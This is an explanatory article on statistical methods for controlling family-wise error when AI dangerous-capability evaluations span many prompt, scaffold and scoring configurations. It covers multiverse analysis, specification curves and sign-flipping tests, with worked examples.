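# Family-Wise Error Control in Dangerous-Capability Evaluations with Many Prompts, Scaffolds and Scoring Rules

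## What a dangerous-capability result claims, and why many configurations raise the risk of error

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something that would raise the risk of severe harm, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks on its own. Evaluators often run such a test in many variants, because a model's score depends on the wording of its instructions, the software around it and the method of scoring its answers. Running more variants makes it more likely that a real capability will appear, but also that some variant will produce a strikingly high score by chance. Family-wise error control uses statistical methods to limit the probability of even one false finding in a whole set of tests.

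### What the results decide

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among the forum's member AI developers, describes several uses of these tests. A developer may compare a new model with an earlier one that it already judged safe to release. It may test for a single skill that experts regard as a bottleneck to an attack, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. Or it may ask novices to attempt a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and measure the difference in their success. Most of these results are comparisons with a reference condition, such as an earlier model or people without AI.

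Developers use published frameworks to tie the results to decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists capability thresholds and matches each with safeguards. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI grades capabilities as High or Critical, and requires safeguards before deployment for a High model and during development for a Critical one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Such a grading can come soon after testing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a few days of internal evaluations of Astra, then an unreleased model, together with expert assessments, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

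A false alarm can delay a release or impose safeguards against a capability the model does not have, while a miss can release a dangerous capability to the public without protection. Developers often have not settled on their tests when the first results come in. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet say in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's safety advisers can respond to a result by approving deployment, asking for stronger protections or asking for further evaluation. Further evaluation is sensible, but each added test is another chance for error.

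### One model, 24 configurations

The harmless task of finding and fixing a bug in a short computer program can illustrate what prompts, scaffolds and scoring rules are. The prompt is the text that gives the model its task, and it might ask the model to list the likely causes before changing anything. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other agents. A simple scaffold lets the model run the program and read the error message. The scoring rule turns the model's output into a pass, a fail or a number. It might award a pass whenever the repaired program satisfies a fixed set of checks.

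A configuration is one combination of a prompt, a scaffold and a scoring rule. Suppose an evaluator has 100 of these repair tasks and writes four prompts for them. She builds three scaffolds: one without tools, one that can run code, and one that can run code and allows five attempts. She also has two scoring rules: the fixed checks, and a judge model, which is a second language model that grades each repair against written criteria. This gives her 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 configurations.

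The evaluator needs only 12 sets of model outputs, however, because each of the 4 × 3 combinations of prompt and scaffold requires its own run, while a new scoring rule can be applied to existing outputs. She collects 1,200 outputs from the model, one for each task in each run, and scores each of them twice. *Best Practice* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a joint effort of nine countries and the European Union, also separates generating outputs from evaluating them. It calls for the same scoring criteria across all models being compared, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find the best a model can do.

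Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, is a deliberate search in which the evaluator repeatedly changes the prompt and checks the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to record which settings they tried and which they discarded.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that some differences between configurations are systematic, so an evaluator cannot treat them all as noise and average them away. Classical test theory treats a score as true ability plus random error. For AI systems, Jo and Wilson add terms for the systematic effects of the question's phrasing, settings such as the randomness of the model's sampling, and context such as standing instructions. For example, a model may be able to repair some programs only when it has a tool for running code. A success that appears in only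 one configuration could therefore reflect either luck or a real capability, and the evaluator needs a way to tell which.

### How the errors add up

For each configuration, the evaluator compares the new model with the reference condition, here an earlier model, on the same 100 tasks. The null hypothesis is that the new model does no better on average than the earlier one in this configuration. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one she observed, if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, she rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, which limits the risk of a false positive in any single test to 5%. Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when the new model is better. It increases with the number of tasks and the size of the improvement.

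The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the whole set. Suppose the new model is no better in any of the 24 configurations, and suppose for the moment that the 24 tests are independent. Each test avoids a false positive with probability 0.95, and all of them avoid one with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself 24 times. Hence

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71.

An evaluator who tests every configuration at the usual significance level has a 71% chance of finding at least one false improvement. On average, she will find 1.2.

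The tests are not independent, because they share their tasks. If the 100 tasks happen to suit the new model, its scores rise in many configurations together. If the evaluator runs the earlier model once and uses that run in several comparisons, a poor run makes the new model look better in all of them. The two scoring rules are applied to the same outputs and will mostly agree. False positives therefore tend to occur together. Their average number stays at 1.2, but more evaluations have none and a few have many, so the chance of at least one falls below 71%. If the two scoring rules always agreed and everything else stayed independent, the evaluator would in effect have 12 tests and a family-wise error rate of 46%. If all 24 configurations always gave the same verdict, the rate would be 5%. The rate for a real evaluation lies somewhere between these extremes, and estimating it requires examining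 how the scores vary together. Because the results are related, eight significant configurations may provide little more evidence than one.

Luck inflates the best score as well as the number of significant ones. Take a model that truly solves half of such tasks in every configuration. With 100 tasks, chance alone moves a score by about five percentage points in either direction, and the highest of 24 independent scores will average about 60%. An evaluator who publishes only her best configuration would overstate the model by ten points without having done anything dishonest. (Shared tasks shrink this figure too.)

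A procedure has weak control of the family-wise error rate if it keeps the rate at or below 5% when no configuration has an effect. It has strong control if it keeps the rate at or below 5% whichever configurations have an effect. An evaluator needs strong control to report which specific configurations show an effect. Suppose she first runs a global test, a single test of the hypothesis that no configuration has an effect, and, if it rejects, reports every configuration with a p-value below 0.05. When no configuration has an effect, the global test does not reject 95% of the time, so the procedure has weak control. Now suppose the new model is better in all eight configurations that allow five attempts and no better in the other 16. The global test will almost certainly reject, and she will then test those 16 configurations with no correction for multiple testing. If the 16 tests are independent,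 the chance of at least one false positive among them is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%.

### Four claims that one result can support

"The new model has the capability" is ambiguous when the evaluation covers 24 configurations. It may mean that the model beats the reference condition in at least one of them. A global test can support that claim, but it does not identify which ones.

It may be a per-configuration claim, meaning that the model does so in a particular configuration, such as the third prompt with the five-attempt scaffold, under the fixed checks. If the evaluator picked that configuration before she ran anything, an ordinary test at 5% is enough. If she picked it because it looked best among the 24, she needs strong control of the family-wise error rate. A significant global test is not enough, because the evidence may come from small improvements spread over many configurations, and the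 top configuration may have scored highest by chance.

The most demanding reading is that the model does better in all 24 configurations. Under this reading, running more tests doesn't raise the risk of a false claim. The evaluator has to reject all 24 null hypotheses, so if one of them is true, a false claim requires a false positive in that configuration, which happens at most 5% of the time. The drawback is lower power, since a single weak prompt can keep the evaluator from making the claim.

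Finally, someone may want to claim that the model shows the capability in none of the configurations. Twenty-four non-significant results do not establish this, because a test with few tasks can miss a real effect. A claim of absence needs a test that starts by assuming the capability is present. OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra reports a failure to show absence, which is weaker than a finding that the capability is present in even one configuration.

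The claim that at least one configuration elicits the capability may well be enough for a decision to add safeguards, since an attacker needs only one method that works. Assessing the threat and repeating the finding require knowing which configuration works, with valid evidence for that particular configuration. A capability that appears only with an elaborate scaffold poses a different threat from one that appears with a plain prompt, and a second team that wants to repeat the finding has to know what to run.

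### Multiverse analysis

Psychology researchers met the same problem when analysing data. A specification is one defensible way of analysing a data set, the statistical counterpart of a configuration. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen et al. (2016) proposed multiverse analysis, which means running and reporting every defensible specification instead of one. They aimed to show how robust a result is and to find the choices it depends on.

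Their example was a pair of published studies on whether women's fertility over the menstrual cycle affects their religiosity and politics. In the first study, of 275 women, the original analysis had found that fertility went with lower religiosity among single women and higher religiosity among women in relationships (p = 0.012). Steegen et al. listed the choices behind that result: which days count as fertile, how to estimate the start of the next period, who counts as single, and whom to exclude. After they removed inconsistent combinations, 120 remained. Seven of these (6%) gave a significant result, close to the 5% expected on average if there were no effect, though the count is not itself a test because the analyses overlap.

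The second study had 210 combinations, and its results were harder to interpret. For four of the five outcomes, between 42% and 57% of the combinations gave a significant result. For social attitudes, most of the disagreement came from how the analysis classified women who described themselves as dating or involved with only one partner. The effect was almost always significant when the analysis counted them as single and disappeared when it counted them as in a relationship.

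Steegen et al.'s method is descriptive, and they state explicitly that it yields no single value for the strength of the evidence and no threshold for calling an effect robust. Girardi, Vesely and colleagues (2024) set out to fill that gap in *Post-selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)*. Specification curve analysis could already test whether an effect exists in at least one specification, but they wanted to identify which specifications show an effect, with strong control of the family-wise error rate.

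Researchers still disagree about the purpose of the practice. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, distinguish those who look mainly at the spread of the estimates from those who insist on reading each estimate together with the choices that produced it. They side with the second group, and there is a good reason to agree in capability evaluation. If the evaluator added four useless prompts to her four good ones, she would have 48 configurations, and the share that show the capability would fall by half even though the model's abilities had not changed.

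Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, applies the idea to AI. She points out that an extra run takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher can search through many set-ups without reporting the search. She demonstrates this with anchoring, the tendency of a number seen earlier to pull a later estimate towards it. Across 2,430 specifications, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have picked almost any conclusion. The specifications included different families of models, so prompts and settings do not account for the whole spread, and anchoring is a behavioural tendency, not a capability.

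Having many possible variants can raise the risk of error even if nobody runs them all. *For Statistical Transparency* (2016) quotes the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who say that multiple comparisons arise even when a researcher carries out a single analysis, because she might have made different choices with different data. An evaluator who tries one scaffold, sees a convincing result and stops has the same problem if a poor result would have led her to try another.

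Configurations are similar to specifications, but the analogy is imperfect. Steegen et al. reanalyzed the same participants' answers under every specification. In the 24-configuration example, only the scoring rules rescore existing outputs, while changing the prompt or scaffold generates new outputs and so adds new randomness. All 24 configurations do use the same tasks, so each task yields 24 differences between the new model and the reference condition, one per configuration. Keeping each task's differences together lets a statistician measure how strongly the tests depend on one another instead of guessing.

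## Specification curve analysis: testing for an effect in at least one analysis

Specification curve analysis measures this dependence by rerunning every analysis on data with the effect removed. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson set out the method in a working paper, *Specification Curve* (2015), and published a revised version as *Specification curve analysis* (2020). The researcher lists the reasonable specifications, plots their results, and runs a joint test of how surprising the whole set of results would be if no specification had a real effect.

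### Listing and plotting

Simonsohn and colleagues call a specification reasonable if it fits the theory under test, is statistically valid, and does not duplicate another one in the set. To list the reasonable specifications, a researcher writes down every decision the analysis requires and every defensible option for each. She then forms every combination of options and removes those that are invalid or redundant. If too many remain to run, she can draw a random sample.

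Simonsohn and colleagues' first example is a disputed 2014 study by Jung and colleagues, which reported that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people find them less threatening and take fewer precautions. Jung and colleagues left out the two deadliest storms, had raters score the femininity of each name from 1 to 11, and tested whether the effect of the name grew with the damage the storm caused. They could just as reasonably have kept the two storms, sorted the names into male and female, or tested for a plain difference in deaths. Simonsohn and colleagues counted five such decisions, which gave 1,728 specifications.

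The plot's upper panel shows the estimates from lowest to highest, and the lower panel marks the choices that produced each one. For the hurricanes, the estimates ran from 1 fewer death to 12 additional deaths. Nearly all (1,704) pointed in the predicted direction, but only 37 were statistically significant. The marks show that a researcher could get a negative estimate only by combining several unusual choices, such as ignoring the year of the storm and using the logarithm of the damage. Researchers have since drawn such plots for AI scaffolds, and an evaluator could do the same for her 24 configurations, marking the prompt, scaffold and scoring rule.

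### The joint test

No simple formula gives the probability of 37 significant results out of 1,728, because the specifications all use the same storms. Simonsohn and colleagues estimate it by resampling. For data from an experiment, where chance decided who received which treatment, the procedure is:

1. Reduce the observed curve to one number, such as the median estimate.
2. Shuffle the column that holds the randomly assigned treatment (here the hurricanes' names) and leave every other column alone. Any remaining link between names and deaths is now a coincidence.
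3. Run every specification on the shuffled data and compute the same number.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Simonsohn and colleagues used 500 shuffles.
5. The p-value is the share of shuffled data sets whose number is at least as extreme as the observed one.

All the specifications run on the same shuffled data, so their results are correlated much as they are in the real data. A specification that gives too many false positives on its own does not invalidate the test, because it gives them in the shuffled data too. The test does require exchangeability, meaning that any storm could have received any name. This assumption is doubtful for hurricanes, which all had names of a single gender before 1979.

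The 2020 version uses three summary numbers: the median estimate, the count of significant results in the predicted direction, and Stouffer's Z. To compute Stouffer's Z, the analyst converts each specification's p-value into a z-score, which is the matching point on a standard normal curve, and combines the K scores:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K) / √K.

If the tests were independent and there were no effect, Z would fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. Dependence widens that range a great deal. *Inference with specification curve analysis*, a guide to the R package specr, shuffles the outcome in an example with 24 specifications to remove any effect, and gets a Z of −5.3. Under a standard normal distribution, the chance of a value at least that extreme would be about one in ten million. The resampled distribution, whose middle 95% ran from −7.0 to 6.8, gave a p-value of 0.128.

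Shuffling does not work for most observational data. If the predictor is correlated with the control variables, shuffling it breaks those correlations along with the effect, and the shuffled data then differ from the real data in more than one way. Simonsohn and colleagues instead impose the null hypothesis on the data and then use the bootstrap, which means drawing new samples from the existing rows. As specr implements it:

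1. Fit each specification k and record its estimate b_k of the effect of the predictor x on the outcome y.
2. Subtract that effect from the outcome: y*_k = y_k − b_k·x_k. Refitting the specification to y*_k gives an estimate of exactly zero.
3. Draw as many rows as the data set has, at random and with replacement, and use the same rows for every specification.
4. Refit every specification to its own adjusted outcome on those rows, and compute the summary numbers.
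5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and compare the observed numbers with the resulting distributions.

An early development version of specr refitted each specification on too many rows, which made the null distributions too narrow and the p-values too small. Its developers have asked anyone who used that version to recompute their results.

### Hurricanes and job applications

Simonsohn and colleagues also reanalysed a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers fictitious résumés under randomly assigned names. Some names were distinctively Black, such as Lakisha and Jamal, and others were not, such as Emily and Greg. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that applicants with Black names received fewer calls back and gained less from having a better résumé. The reanalysis crossed two regression models, three samples (men, women and both) and 15 measures of résumé quality, for 90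 specifications. The 2015 version of the method used the share of estimates in the predicted direction where the 2020 version uses Stouffer's Z, and it gave these results:

| Finding | Specifications | Median estimate | In predicted direction | Significant in predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine-named hurricanes kill more people | 1,728 | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.459) | 1,704 (p = 0.156) | 37 (p = 0.850) |
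| Black names receive fewer calls back | 90 | 3.1 percentage points fewer (p < 0.002) | 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 (p < 0.002) |
| Black names gain less from a better résumé | 90 | 2.0 percentage points less (p = 0.030) | 79 (p = 0.13) | 13 (p = 0.162) |

The hurricane finding fails on every measure. Of the 500 shuffled data sets, 425 had at least 37 significant results, so chance alone usually produces at least as many as the real names did.

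Even for the strong finding on calls back, the number of estimates that share a direction is not significant. All 90 estimates agree, but about a quarter of the shuffled data sets also produced 90 estimates that agreed. The 90 specifications are close variants of one another, and the 15 measures of résumé quality bear mainly on the other finding. An evaluator who reports that a new model beat the old one in all 24 configurations may have the same problem.

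The finding on résumé quality depends on the choice of summary statistic. The median gives p = 0.030, while the other two give p-values above 0.1. Picking the smallest of three p-values is itself multiple testing, and the simplest correction, multiplying it by three, gives 0.09. A researcher who wants a single verdict should therefore choose the statistic before running the test.

### What a rejection supports

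The joint test is a global test, so rejecting its null hypothesis supports only the claim that at least one specification has an effect. Girardi and colleagues point out that this amounts to weak control of the family-wise error rate. In the résumé experiment, 85 specifications were individually significant and the joint test rejected the null decisively, but that rejection does not establish an effect in any particular one of the 85. The effect could in principle have been confined to the specifications that analysed only women.

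The usual summary statistics are also poor at detecting an effect that exists in only a few configurations. In the earlier example, the new model is better only in the eight configurations that allow five attempts, so the median of the 24 estimates falls among the 16 configurations with no effect and barely moves. Counting significant results may not reveal the effect either, since eight significant positive results out of 24 were still within the 95% range expected by chance in specr's example. Stouffer's Z also dilutes a concentrated effect. If one configuration has a z-score of 5 and the other 23 have a score of 0, Z is 5/√24, or about 1, whereas 24 configurations with an unremarkable score of 1 each give a Z of 4.9.

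This is reasonable when the specifications are interchangeable ways to measure one effect. Simonsohn and colleagues simulated that case with five imperfect measures of the same predictor, all of which carried a real effect. The joint test had more power than any of the five separate tests, and Stouffer's Z had the most. But evaluators often try several scaffolds because a capability may appear with only one of them, and then a summary number that tracks the single largest result is a better choice.

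### Why the bootstrap fails for pass/fail results

The bootstrap version of the test has a more basic problem when tasks are scored as pass or fail, as they are in most capability evaluations. Analysts usually model such data with logistic regression, which works on the log-odds, or logit, of success: ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a pass. Simonsohn and colleagues extended their bootstrap to such models by converting each outcome to the model's scale, subtracting the estimated effect there, and converting back. Girardi and colleagues showed that this procedure leaves pass/fail outcomes unchanged, so it doesn't remove the estimated effect.

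Suppose the earlier model passes 40 of 100 tasks and the new model passes 60. The log-odds are −0.41 and 0.41, so the estimated effect is 0.81. To impose the null hypothesis, the analyst has to lower the new model's pass rate to 40%, which could be done by subtracting 0.81 from the log-odds of 60%. The procedure instead subtracts 0.81 from the logit of each individual outcome, and each outcome is either 1 or 0. The logits of 1 and 0 are infinity and minus infinity, so the subtraction leaves them unchanged and they convert back to 1 and 0. The new model therefore still passes 60 tasks after the adjustment, and the data meant to represent the null hypothesis contain the whole effect.

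The bootstrap estimates then cluster around 0.81 instead of zero. About half of them are at least as large as the observed estimate, so the p-value is near 0.5 however strong the effect is. The test therefore produces few false positives but also misses almost every real effect. In Girardi and colleagues' simulations with pass/fail outcomes, the joint bootstrap test was far too conservative. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, that error would make a capable model look safe.

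Counts, such as the number of steps a model completes, pose a related difficulty. Analysts often model them on a logarithmic scale, where a count of zero also becomes minus infinity and cannot be shifted, though larger counts can. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In a simulation with counts, Simonsohn and colleagues found that Poisson regressions, a standard model for counts, gave false positives more than 40% of the time, while the false-positive rate of their joint test stayed at or just above 5%. Girardi and colleagues added a confounding variable, one related to both the predictor and the outcome, to that design and found that the joint test's false-positive rate exceeded 5% in most cases.

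The failure comes from one way of imposing the null hypothesis, and an evaluator can avoid it. She could fit a linear model to the pass rate. Subtracting the estimated effect of 0.2 from each of the new model's outcomes then turns passes into 0.8 and fails into −0.2. No real task could have those scores, but their average is 0.4, as the null hypothesis requires. specr's function for the joint test accepts only linear models and stops if given a logistic regression. If both models attempt the same tasks, she could instead swap their results on randomly chosen tasks, without subtracting anything, making each swap in all 24 configurations at once. Each swap reverses the sign of the difference between the models on that task, as in the sign-flipping test.

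### Which specifications belong together

In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) raise a more general objection to the list of specifications. They argue that a specification curve is interpretable only if the choices behind it are truly arbitrary, and that researchers rarely check this. Options can differ in how well they measure the thing of interest, how precisely they estimate the effect, or which effect they estimate. Researchers should drop the other options if one is clearly better, and treat the analysis as exploratory if they cannot tell.

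Their main worry is that most of the analyses in a specification curve include at least one poorly justified choice. If an analysis involves five decisions with two options each, and one option is always better justified, only one combination in 32, or 3%, makes the right choice throughout. With three options per decision, the figure is 0.4%. The median of such a curve therefore mostly reflects bad analyses. As an example, they cite Orben and Przybylski's study of adolescents' well-being and use of digital technology. One questionnaire in the study had 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that about 80% of the variation in scores was signal and the rest noise. A single item would have a reliability of about 0.14, yet Orben and Przybylski included more than 15,000 measures made from subsets of items.

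Mixing different effects is arguably worse than mixing good and bad measures of one effect. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, require all specifications to address a common target quantity, or at least comparable ones, since otherwise results may differ only because the question changed. The hurricane curve is open to this criticism. Some of its specifications test whether feminine names go with more deaths overall, and others test whether they do so more strongly in destructive storms. Simonsohn and colleagues put every estimate on one scale, additional deaths, but the specifications still address different questions.

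Simonsohn and colleagues, who defend the method, accept that only an expert can draw up the list and that different experts will draw up different lists. They reply that a curve shows whether a disagreement comes from the lists or from selective reporting within them. Critics of the hurricane study had argued about whether to include the deadliest storms and how to treat damage. The curve showed that even someone who agreed with the original study on both points would lose the significant result by changing almost any other arbitrary choice, so readers did not need to settle the argument first. *The Many Worlds of Analysis*, the opening chapter of Young and Cumberworth's book *Multiverse Analysis*, argues more broadly that a multiverse shows how far a result depends on the evidence and how far on the researcher's choices.

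That defence works best when nearly all the results agree. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe a case where it worked less well. Orben and Przybylski's specification curve had suggested only a small negative association between social media use and well-being for adolescents in general, but Twenge and colleagues drew their own curve from the same data and found a substantial one for girls. Rohrer and her colleagues value the multiverse for criticism but warn against relying on it for inference. They also see a practical weakness in Del Giudice and Gangestad's remedy, since a researcher who has not registered her plan in advance can declare two options equivalent or not, whichever suits her result. Because of such doubts, the developers of specr left the joint test out of their package for years and added it only after frequent requests.

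For capability evaluations, the objection to the median is a strong one. Evaluators choose scaffolds because they expect them to differ, and an average over a model without tools and a model with tools and five attempts describes no situation anyone needs to assess. The objection is weaker against the claim that at least one configuration shows an effect. Useless configurations reduce the test's power but do not create extra false positives, because they enter the null distribution too. Invalid configurations are more dangerous. If the judge model gives higher scores to the new model's style of writing, the scores really do differ and the joint test can correctly reject the null hypothesis, even though the new model is no more capable. The test does not identify the configurations responsible, so the evaluator cannot tell from the rejection whether the flawed scoring rule produced it.

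## The sign-flipping test for a single configuration

To identify which configurations show an effect, an evaluator first needs a valid test for each one. The sign-flipping test compares a configuration with its reference condition task by task. It also works for pass/fail scores, unlike the bootstrap used in specification curve analysis.

### Reversing the differences

In one configuration of the program-repair evaluation, a judge model scores each repair from 0 to 1. For each task, the evaluator subtracts the earlier model's score from the new model's. On five tasks, the differences might be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, which add up to 0.9.

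The null hypothesis is that the two models are exchangeable on every task, meaning that the same two scores were equally likely to occur with the models swapped. Swapping the scores on a task reverses the sign of its difference. If the null hypothesis is true, the evaluator can therefore keep the sizes of the differences, try every combination of signs, and count how many give a total at least as large as hers. Five tasks have 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Three of them give a total of at least 0.9, so the p-value is 3/32, or 0.094.

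With 100 tasks there are too many combinations to try, so she samples them:

1. Add up the observed differences.
2. Toss a fair coin for each task, reverse the sign of its difference if the coin lands tails, and add up the results.
3. Repeat step 2, say, 999 times.
4. The p-value is the share of the 1,000 totals, including the observed one, that are at least as large as the observed total.

*evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for comparing language models, tries every combination of signs for up to 12 tasks and a sample of combinations for more. The idea dates to the statistician Ronald Fisher's work in 1935. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) states that the test is valid for any number of pairs if reversing any of the signs leaves the joint distribution of the differences unchanged. However, a small number of pairs limits the strength of the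 evidence. With five tasks, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32, or 0.031.

The condition on the joint distribution can fail when tasks come in families. A model that solves one variant of a problem will often solve the others, so the differences within a family tend to share a sign, and reversing them one by one would break that link. In *FDE-Bench*, Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents on 136 software-deployment tasks and reversed the signs of whole families together. There were only 14 families, so there were 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible sign combinations. The best model solved 75.0% of the tasks and the second-best 72.8%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.59). The best model's lead over a smaller model from the same developer was much clearer (p = 0.0015).

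### Pass/fail scores and McNemar's test

With pass/fail scores and one run per task, each difference is 1 if only the new model passes, −1 if only the earlier model passes, and 0 if both get the same score. Reversing the sign of a zero doesn't change it, so only the tasks where the models' scores differ affect the test result.

Suppose the models agree on 88 of the 100 tasks, the new model alone passes 10, and the earlier model alone passes 2. Reversing signs at random then amounts to tossing 12 coins, and the p-value is the chance of at least 10 heads:

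(66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 ≈ 0.019.

This is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes/no results. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives it the same way from Fisher's null hypothesis. If the new model alone passes b tasks and the earlier model alone passes c, the one-sided p-value is the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

The p-value depends on how often the models disagree as well as on the gap between their scores. In the example, the new model gains eight percentage points. If the models had disagreed on 40 tasks, 24 to 16, the gain would be the same, but the p-value would be 0.13.

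Some comparisons produce few disagreements. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tests how AI agents that handle email cope with differently worded requests. Across 114 comparisons, the median number of disagreements was 18, and 20 comparisons had fewer than 10. The paper uses the exact test for these because a bootstrap over all the items would make the average look stable when only a handful of items had changed, all in the same direction, and would give too many false positives. With fewer than five disagreements, the exact one-sided test cannot reach the 5% level.

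The exact test tends to be conservative because its p-value can take only certain values, which usually don't include 5%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the mid-p version for pass/fail scores, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. In the example, this lowers the p-value from 0.019 to 0.011. The mid-p version's false-positive rate can slightly exceed 5%, so an evaluator who needs a guarantee should keep the exact version.

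An AI model can give different answers to the same question, so two equally capable models will disagree on some tasks by chance. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran an AI agent on the same patient descriptions and found that its clinical decision changed in 8.7% of the comparisons between runs. They also show that one run per task is still enough for a valid test. If both models pass a task with the same probability p, the chance that only the new model passes is p(1 − p), which is also the chance that only the earlier one passes. The evaluator doesn't need to know p, which can differ from task to task.

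The evaluator needs to record which model passed each time the two disagree. If one model's pass probability on a task is 10 percentage points higher than the other's, their expected rate of disagreement is only 0.1², or one percentage point, above the average rate at which each model disagrees with itself across repeated runs. In most evaluations, a count of disagreements alone would miss this difference.

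### From differences to score contributions

*Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (Hemerik, Goeman and Finos, 2020) extended the test from paired differences to regression models. In a regression model, the probability of each observation depends on the size of the effect, β. The score contribution of observation i, ν_i, is the slope of the logarithm of that probability with respect to β, at the null hypothesis's value of β. If ν_i is positive, a slightly larger β would fit the observation better. In the simplest model for paired differences, ν_i is the difference divided by a constant, so flipping the signs of the contributions gives the same test as before.

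The test statistic is

T_j = n^(−1/2) Σ g_ji ν_i,

where n is the number of observations and each g_ji is 1 or −1. In the first set of signs every g is 1, so T₁ is the observed statistic. The evaluator draws the other sets at random, for a total of w sets. With w = 1,000 and a significance level α of 5%, she rejects the null hypothesis if T₁ is larger than the 950th value when all 1,000 are sorted from lowest to highest.

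Theorem 1 of Hemerik and colleagues gives conditions under which this works in large samples. The contributions must be independent and have finite variances, none may dominate the sum, and the null hypothesis must imply that each has mean zero. As n grows, the false-positive rate then approaches αw rounded down to a whole number, divided by w. For w = 1,000 that limit is exactly 5%, so the test is asymptotically exact.

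The theorem does not require the contributions to be symmetric. Reversing a contribution's sign leaves its square unchanged, so every T_j has mean zero and the same variance under the null hypothesis. The random signs also make the T_j uncorrelated. With many observations, the central limit theorem makes them jointly normal, and uncorrelated jointly normal variables are independent. The observed statistic is then one of w independent draws from the same distribution, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top 5%.

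The test requires a stronger assumption for small samples. By Proposition 4, the false-positive rate is at most α for any n if the contributions are independent and each is symmetric around zero. For pass/fail scores, the rate is usually somewhat below α because of ties.

The two results require different assumptions about the data, and an evaluator with only 30 tasks should check for symmetry rather than rely on a large-sample theorem.

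To show that a new model is better, an evaluator has to reject the one-sided hypothesis that it is equal or worse, under which each contribution has a mean of zero or less. Hemerik and colleagues prove that the false-positive rate still stays at or below α, apart from an error that vanishes as n grows. For McNemar's test, the rate stays at or below α even in small samples, because if the new model is no better on any task, each disagreement favours it with probability at most one half.

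The test also works when observations vary by very different amounts, because it never estimates a common variance. Hemerik and colleagues simulated ten observations, each with a standard deviation about 2.7 times that of the one before. The usual t-test gave false-positive rates far from the intended level, while the sign-flipping test is exact in this setting. When all ten had the same standard deviation, the two tests had virtually the same power. Evaluation tasks differ in this way because a model's results are much noisier on a task it passes half the time than on one it almost always passes.

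### Adjusting for other variables

Some comparisons have no natural pairs. In a study of whether a model helps novices, different people work with and without it, and their laboratory experience may also affect their success. Experience is a nuisance variable, which the evaluator has to account for but is not trying to study.

She can use logistic regression, with x_i = 1 for people who have the model and 0 for the others. Under the null hypothesis the model makes no difference, so she first predicts each person's chance of success, μ̂_i, from experience alone. Each person's basic score contribution is x_i(y_i − μ̂_i), where y_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

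Estimating the role of experience from the same data causes a problem. If people with the model happen to have more experience, the fitted role of experience absorbs part of the apparent effect of the model. The observed statistic then varies less than the sign-flipped ones, and the test rejects too rarely, even in large samples. Hemerik and colleagues correct for this with the effective score, which replaces x_i with the part of it that the nuisance variables cannot predict:

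ν*_i = (x_i − x̂_i)(y_i − μ̂_i).

Here x̂_i is the prediction of x_i from the nuisance variables in a weighted regression. Suppose 40 novices take part, half of them with the model, and the evaluator adjusts for nothing except the overall success rate. Nine people succeed with the model and three without it, so μ̂_i is 0.3 and x̂_i is 0.5 for everyone. The contributions are then:

| | Success | Failure |
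|---|---|---|
| With the model | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.15 |
| Without the model | −0.5 × 0.7 = −0.35 | −0.5 × (−0.3) = 0.15 |

The 40 contributions add up to 3.0, and the test compares this total with the totals after randomly flipping the contributions' signs. Both groups' contributions matter because a failure without the model counts as evidence in the model's favour.

The choice of test can change a p-value substantially. Hemerik and colleagues used 54 observations from a weaving data set to test whether the number of breaks in the yarn depended on the type of wool. A standard Poisson test gave p = 0.00006, but it assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean, and here the variance was much larger. The sign-flipping test gave p = 0.113 with basic scores and p = 0.065 with effective scores. A Poisson test could similarly mislead evaluators who count the steps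 a model completes.

The effective score has the opposite fault in small samples, where it tends to reject too often. De Santis, Goeman and colleagues (2022), in *Inference in generalized linear models with robustness to misspecified variances*, trace this to the fitted nuisance variables, which remove some of the variation from the residuals y_i − μ̂_i. The weights x_i − x̂_i are uncorrelated with the nuisance variables, so the observed score loses nothing. Random signs break that arrangement, and the flipped scores come out slightly less variable than the observed one. De Santis and colleagues therefore calculate the variance that each set of signs F would produce and divide by its square root:

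S*(F) = S(F) / √var(S(F) | F).

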